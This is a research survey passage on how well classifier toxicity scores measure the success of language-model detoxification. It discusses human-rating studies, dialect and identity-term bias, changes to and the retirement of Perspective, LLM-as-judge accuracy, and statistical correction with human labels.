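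## Do lower toxicity scores mean less toxic text?

Nearly all the evidence on detoxification comes from classifiers, and in some tests, including SConE's, the same classifier both steered the text and scored it. A lower score can mean that a method removed toxic text, or that it replaced recognizable insults with ones the classifier misses. Only human raters can tell which happened. The largest study using human raters suggests that big drops in average score reflect less toxic text, but that high toxicity scores become unreliable once most of the toxic text is gone.

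### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings for their 1.4-billion-parameter model and for versions detoxified with filtered training data, PPLM, best-of-4 filtering or a combination of these. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each of the 300 continuations per setting. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity, choosing between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

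Few continuations score highly after detoxification, so a random sample would have contained hardly any. The team picked extra high-scoring continuations and gave them less weight in the averages to compensate.

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 overall. Such disagreement is typical of toxicity labeling. It makes a single label weak evidence, but an average over hundreds of labels is much steadier.

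Average human toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. The raters also saw little loss of quality. The share of text they found grammatical changed by at most 4%, and the shares they found comprehensible and consistent with the prompt each changed by at most 1%.

After strong detoxification, most of the individual continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms when compared with human ratings, and the problem got worse as the team made the intervention stronger or combined several methods. The question put to raters may explain part of the mismatch, since a continuation that repeats an insult from the prompt can score highly without adding to the toxicity. Cut-off words probably contributed little, because the team used longer continuations here and removed unfinished sentences. Scores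 and ratings tended to agree more on longer text.

### Why false alarms take over

A classifier's false alarms come from harmless text, so removing toxic text does not remove them. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a method cuts the true toxic share from 4% to 0.2%, the flagged share falls from about 4.6% to 1.2%, and most of the remaining flags are false alarms.

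| Share of all texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 4% | 0.2% |
| Toxic and flagged | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.96% | 1.0% |
| All flagged texts | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of flagged texts | 21% | 85% |

True toxicity has fallen by a factor of 20, but the measured rate by a factor of only about 4. Toxic texts that the classifier misses have the opposite effect, making the reduction look larger than it is. If a method removed every text that this classifier flags and nothing else, the measured rate would be zero, but about 0.4% of the remaining texts would still be toxic.

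Identity terms cause many false alarms. When a model was trained on only the cleanest 22% of documents, 30.2% of its outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw had found the same weakness in its own early tests, where the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Lowering such a model's scores further might mainly remove mentions of gay people. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions would lower toxicity as people judge it.

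### Side effects of filtering the training data

The "gay" figure comes from a model trained on filtered data, as do most of the side effects that Welbl and colleagues measured. Inference-time methods may not produce the same results.

The team measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups, using loss per token, where lower is better. The unmodified model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase afterwards.

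The team found a similar pattern for dialect. Filtering widened the gap in loss between tweets in African-American English and tweets in White-aligned English, their term for the English associated with white Americans. Before filtering, loss was higher for African-American English, at 5.53 against 4.77, probably because it makes up only 0.07% of the documents in the training collection.

They then used the tweets as prompts. The table gives toxicity probability at k = 25 and the average human rating of 100 continuations per cell, with standard errors in parentheses.

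| Model | TP, African-American English | TP, White-aligned English | Human rating, African-American English | Human rating, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Trained on filtered data | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective measured more toxicity after African-American English prompts, but human raters found similar levels for both dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic scores, but the human sample is too small to settle the point. If every prompt carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The human comparison has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could not have detected a gap of that size. The ratings are therefore consistent with either a biased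 classifier or a small real difference.

### Side effects of inference-time methods

Welbl and colleagues reported that best-of-4 filtering increased loss only slightly, but they also proved that the increase would stay small even if the filter were badly biased. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence. They applied three inference-time methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi and best-of-10. They also compared a fourth method, further training on non-toxic comments, which changes the model's weights.

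The first test measured how well the modified models predicted non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With GeDi, the bias grew with the steering strength. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times at strong settings.

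That ratio exaggerates what a reader would notice. Perplexity on existing text rises sharply when a method pushes even a few of the text's tokens close to zero probability. In a 20-token text, reducing one token's probability by a factor of 10²⁰ multiplies perplexity by ten. At GeDi's recommended strength, perplexity was almost infinite, although the method still generates readable text at that setting.

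Xu and colleagues also tested the generated text. They used the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English as prompts, and generated 30 more tokens for each. Three crowdworkers compared each result with a continuation from unmodified GPT-2. All the methods lowered toxicity, though best-of-10 helped least, because GPT-2 rarely produced a non-toxic continuation of a toxic prompt. Quality was consistently worse after African-American English prompts, with the biggest drop in staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often after African-American English prompts as after White-aligned ones. With 50 prompts per dialect, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

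Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labeled comments used for training. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A classifier trained on such comments learns to associate the dialect and the names with toxicity. Some of the overall loss of quality comes instead from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets.

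Best-of-N can turn a slight bias in the classifier into a large one in the output. Suppose a model produces nothing toxic, a tenth of its continuations mention a minority group, and the classifier scores those slightly higher than all the others. Best-of-10 would then return a continuation that mentions the group only when all ten samples do, which happens once in 10 billion times. If every continuation scores below 0.5, a filter that accepts any text below that threshold would leave the frequency of these mentions unchanged. A yes-or-no filter is therefore safer than ranking when small differences in score reflect bias.

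Another harm is that people who write in African-American English may have to switch dialect to get a sensible continuation. Xu and colleagues also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### When one classifier both steers and scores

If the same classifier selects the text and later evaluates it, the evaluation cannot reveal that classifier's mistakes. A second classifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of those and passes all the harmless ones. Then 1.1% of the accepted texts are toxic.

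| Evaluation classifier | Measured toxic share |
|---|---|
| The filter's own classifier | 0% |
| A different one that misses half of what the filter missed | 0.55% |
| A different one that misses 10% of toxic text, independently of the filter | 0.99% |

Independent evaluation is hard because so much toxicity research uses data or tools from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which Perspective labeled training data, graded the models trained on it, and supplied the benchmarks for both. They cite DExperts as an example, although its helper models learned from human ratings rather than Perspective's labels. Jigsaw had published those ratings, however, and Perspective both sorted the test prompts and scored the output.

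Rescoring with another classifier is still worthwhile. It greatly reduced TIDE's lead over reward-augmented decoding, but Troshin and colleagues got the same relative results for their reward models from Perspective and from an open RoBERTa classifier. Their conclusion therefore does not depend on one company's model, although the two classifiers could share an error.

### What classifiers miss

Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. It often misses implicit hate, which relies on background knowledge instead of slurs. It also flags some harmless text, including replies that condemn hate and slurs that a group has reclaimed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective with human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33 out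 of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged.

These errors matter for detoxification because a steered model can swap a slur for a politely worded stereotype. The score would fall either way.

Perspective's labels also don't match its published definition, which requires a comment to be both offensive and likely to drive someone away. The instructions for raters required only one of the two. People also disagree about what is toxic. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) tested Perspective against young people's judgments of toxicity and measured an accuracy of only 44%.

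Scores are even less comparable across languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) showed that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite another case, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a method would perform in Hindi or German. A common workaround is to translate text into English before scoring it, but Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translation can add or hide toxicity. They describe two better starting points. RTP-LX adapts prompts to 28 languages and includes labels from native speakers, and PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts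 in 17 languages.

### How updates to Perspective changed the rankings

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without numbering the versions or announcing every change. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the HELM benchmark's stored text. Of the 37 models, 24 changed rank on toxic fraction and 21 on expected maximum toxicity.

HELM scored each model when it was added to the benchmark, so the original ranking mixed several versions of Perspective. Rescoring left the newest models' scores unchanged but changed the older models' scores, usually lowering them. A model could therefore look worse than a newer one because Perspective had scored it earlier. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top, so the ranking was more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

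An update can affect some detoxification methods more than others. After rescoring, UDDIA's outputs looked more toxic relative to those of the other methods, while outputs from models further trained on non-toxic text looked less toxic. A fixed conversion between old and new scores could not have corrected for both changes.

Some of the changes were probably improvements. Many of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". Only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest score increases were for prompts with slurs. If the older version wrongly flagged identity terms more often, some methods in early papers may have scored better because they avoided those terms.

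Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped considering requests for Perspective access in February 2026. The service closes on December 31, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

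Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 examined Perspective itself. The reviewers conclude that it was never fit for such a central role.

Their archive has scores for 5.9 million of the roughly 6.2 million texts they submitted between May 22 and August 28, 2026. Most of the texts without scores were in languages that Perspective does not support. The archive gives six scores per text, including toxicity, insult and threat, and records the time of each request instead of a version number. It identifies each text but does not include it, so users have to download the original data sets and match the entries.

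For a replacement, Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements.

| Requirement | What the replacement should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | give every version a citable number, and record the model, data and metric |
| Validity | state what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | return a score that reflects how far people agree |
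| Languages | report accuracy separately for each language |
| Independence | be open source, and separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | open its weights, training data and labeling instructions to audit |
| Legitimacy | define toxicity with the communities affected, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | publish independent audits and the changes that follow |
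| Sustainability | spread its funding so that no single funder can end it |

No existing classifier meets even the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three Jigsaw data sets, covers seven languages compared with Perspective's 18, and treats profanity as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because they accept a written definition of harm, but two teams using different definitions would get different results from the same model.

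In the meantime, the team recommends classifiers with public weights, which solve the problem of silent updates but don't remove a classifier's biases.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a general language model whether a text is toxic. Such a judge can be much more accurate than Perspective, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model chosen. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity in communities around romance video games, compared seven detectors with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic posts that the detector flagged. The table shows one of two sets of results for six of the detectors.

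| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The smaller GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o, which caught only 10% of toxic posts in the other set. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worse than Perspective. Size and general ability therefore don't reliably predict how well a model detects toxicity, and a judge needs to be tested on the kind of text it will score.

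Newer models can also agree fairly well with human labels. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's labels for 766 social media posts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 112 of the posts were toxic, so the estimate is rough.

The prompt and the rating scale also affect the result. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 240 judge designs on sentiment and toxicity. The average error exceeded half a point for 83% of the toxicity judges but only 3% of the sentiment judges. Detoxify and Perspective were further off, underrating toxicity by an average of 1.03 and 0.82 points.

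A language model judge can rate the severity of toxicity directly. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used language models this way because Perspective and Detoxify estimate only how likely a text is to be toxic. The language models' ratings on a five-point scale correlated reasonably well with human ratings.

Changing the evaluator can change which method ranks first. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences that ranked first in several languages on automatic metrics, but third when a language model judged the results.

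### When a good judge gives the wrong answer

Language models can also mistake direct address for toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found this bias in all seven models it compared with crowd labels for news comments. On 1.25 million comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic ones without the word "you" and 51% of the non-toxic ones with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku also labeled a friendly sentence recommending an article to "you" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

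Such a bias could make a detoxification method look effective when it has only changed the style. Suppose a model writes nothing toxic, but a fifth of its texts contain four or more second-person words and the rest contain none. At Haiku's error rates, the judge would flag about 20% of the texts. If steering reduced the share of texts with second-person words from a fifth to a twentieth, the judge would flag 14%, and toxicity would appear to fall by 30%. The effect should be smaller for 20-token continuations, which seldom contain so many second-person words. Haiku did not have this bias on dialogues between people and chatbots, so a researcher would have to test for it on base-model text.

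A classifier can agree well with human labels overall and still give a misleading comparison if its errors differ between the things compared. In detoxification, those are the texts before and after steering. With both models set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma 3 27B did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising deeper in a conversation, while Gemma's labels and the crowd's showed it falling.

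### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers can combine a cheap judge with a small number of human labels. The judge scores every text, people label a random sample, and the difference in the sample corrects the total:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all texts + (human rate − judge's rate) in the sample

Suppose a judge flags 6.4% of 10,000 continuations. In a random sample of 500, it flags 30 (6%), while people label 25 (5%) toxic. The judge's rate is 1 percentage point too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 6.4 − 1 = 5.4%. If the judge and the people disagree on 11 of the 500 texts, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone.

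The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, because the texts that people label are chosen at random. But a judge that often disagrees with people makes the estimate less precise, and can make it worse than using the human labels alone. Yue and Vance refined the method to focus human labeling on the texts that matter most. In simulated tests, its margins of error were reliable with 250 or more labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly uses statistical tests that account for a judge's errors, and includes experiments on toxicity classifiers built from small models such as Llama 3.2 1B.

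People need to label a separate sample of text for each detoxification method. Welbl and colleagues found that false alarms became more common as toxicity fell, so a correction estimated from the unmodified model's text would be wrong for the steered text. Measuring toxicity probability also takes more labeling than measuring the toxic fraction. A prompt counts if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so people would have to label all 25 for each sampled prompt.

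### How to compare old results with new ones

If a paper has published its continuations, a researcher can score them, the prompts and any new text with one open classifier. This makes the results comparable, whichever version of Perspective the paper used. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating scores as outdated if the scored text is unavailable. The safest option is then to rerun the old method, which is often practical for small models.

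Dividing each result by the same paper's figure for the unmodified model is a weaker substitute. By that measure, DExperts cut toxicity probability by 75% in its original test and by 92% in Deng and Raffel's later table, even though both scored the same steered text. The newer version of Perspective probably explains much of the difference, but the sampling settings for the unmodified model may also have differed between the two tables.

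The archive offers another way to compare old and new results, because it includes 198,231 entries from RealToxicityPrompts, a data set released with its 2020 scores. Someone could run an open classifier on the same texts and find the threshold at which it flags as many as Perspective did in 2020 or in 2026. That would put old and new results for unmodified models on a roughly common scale. The comparison would be less reliable for detoxified text, which contains fewer obvious insults and a larger share of the cases on which classifiers disagree.
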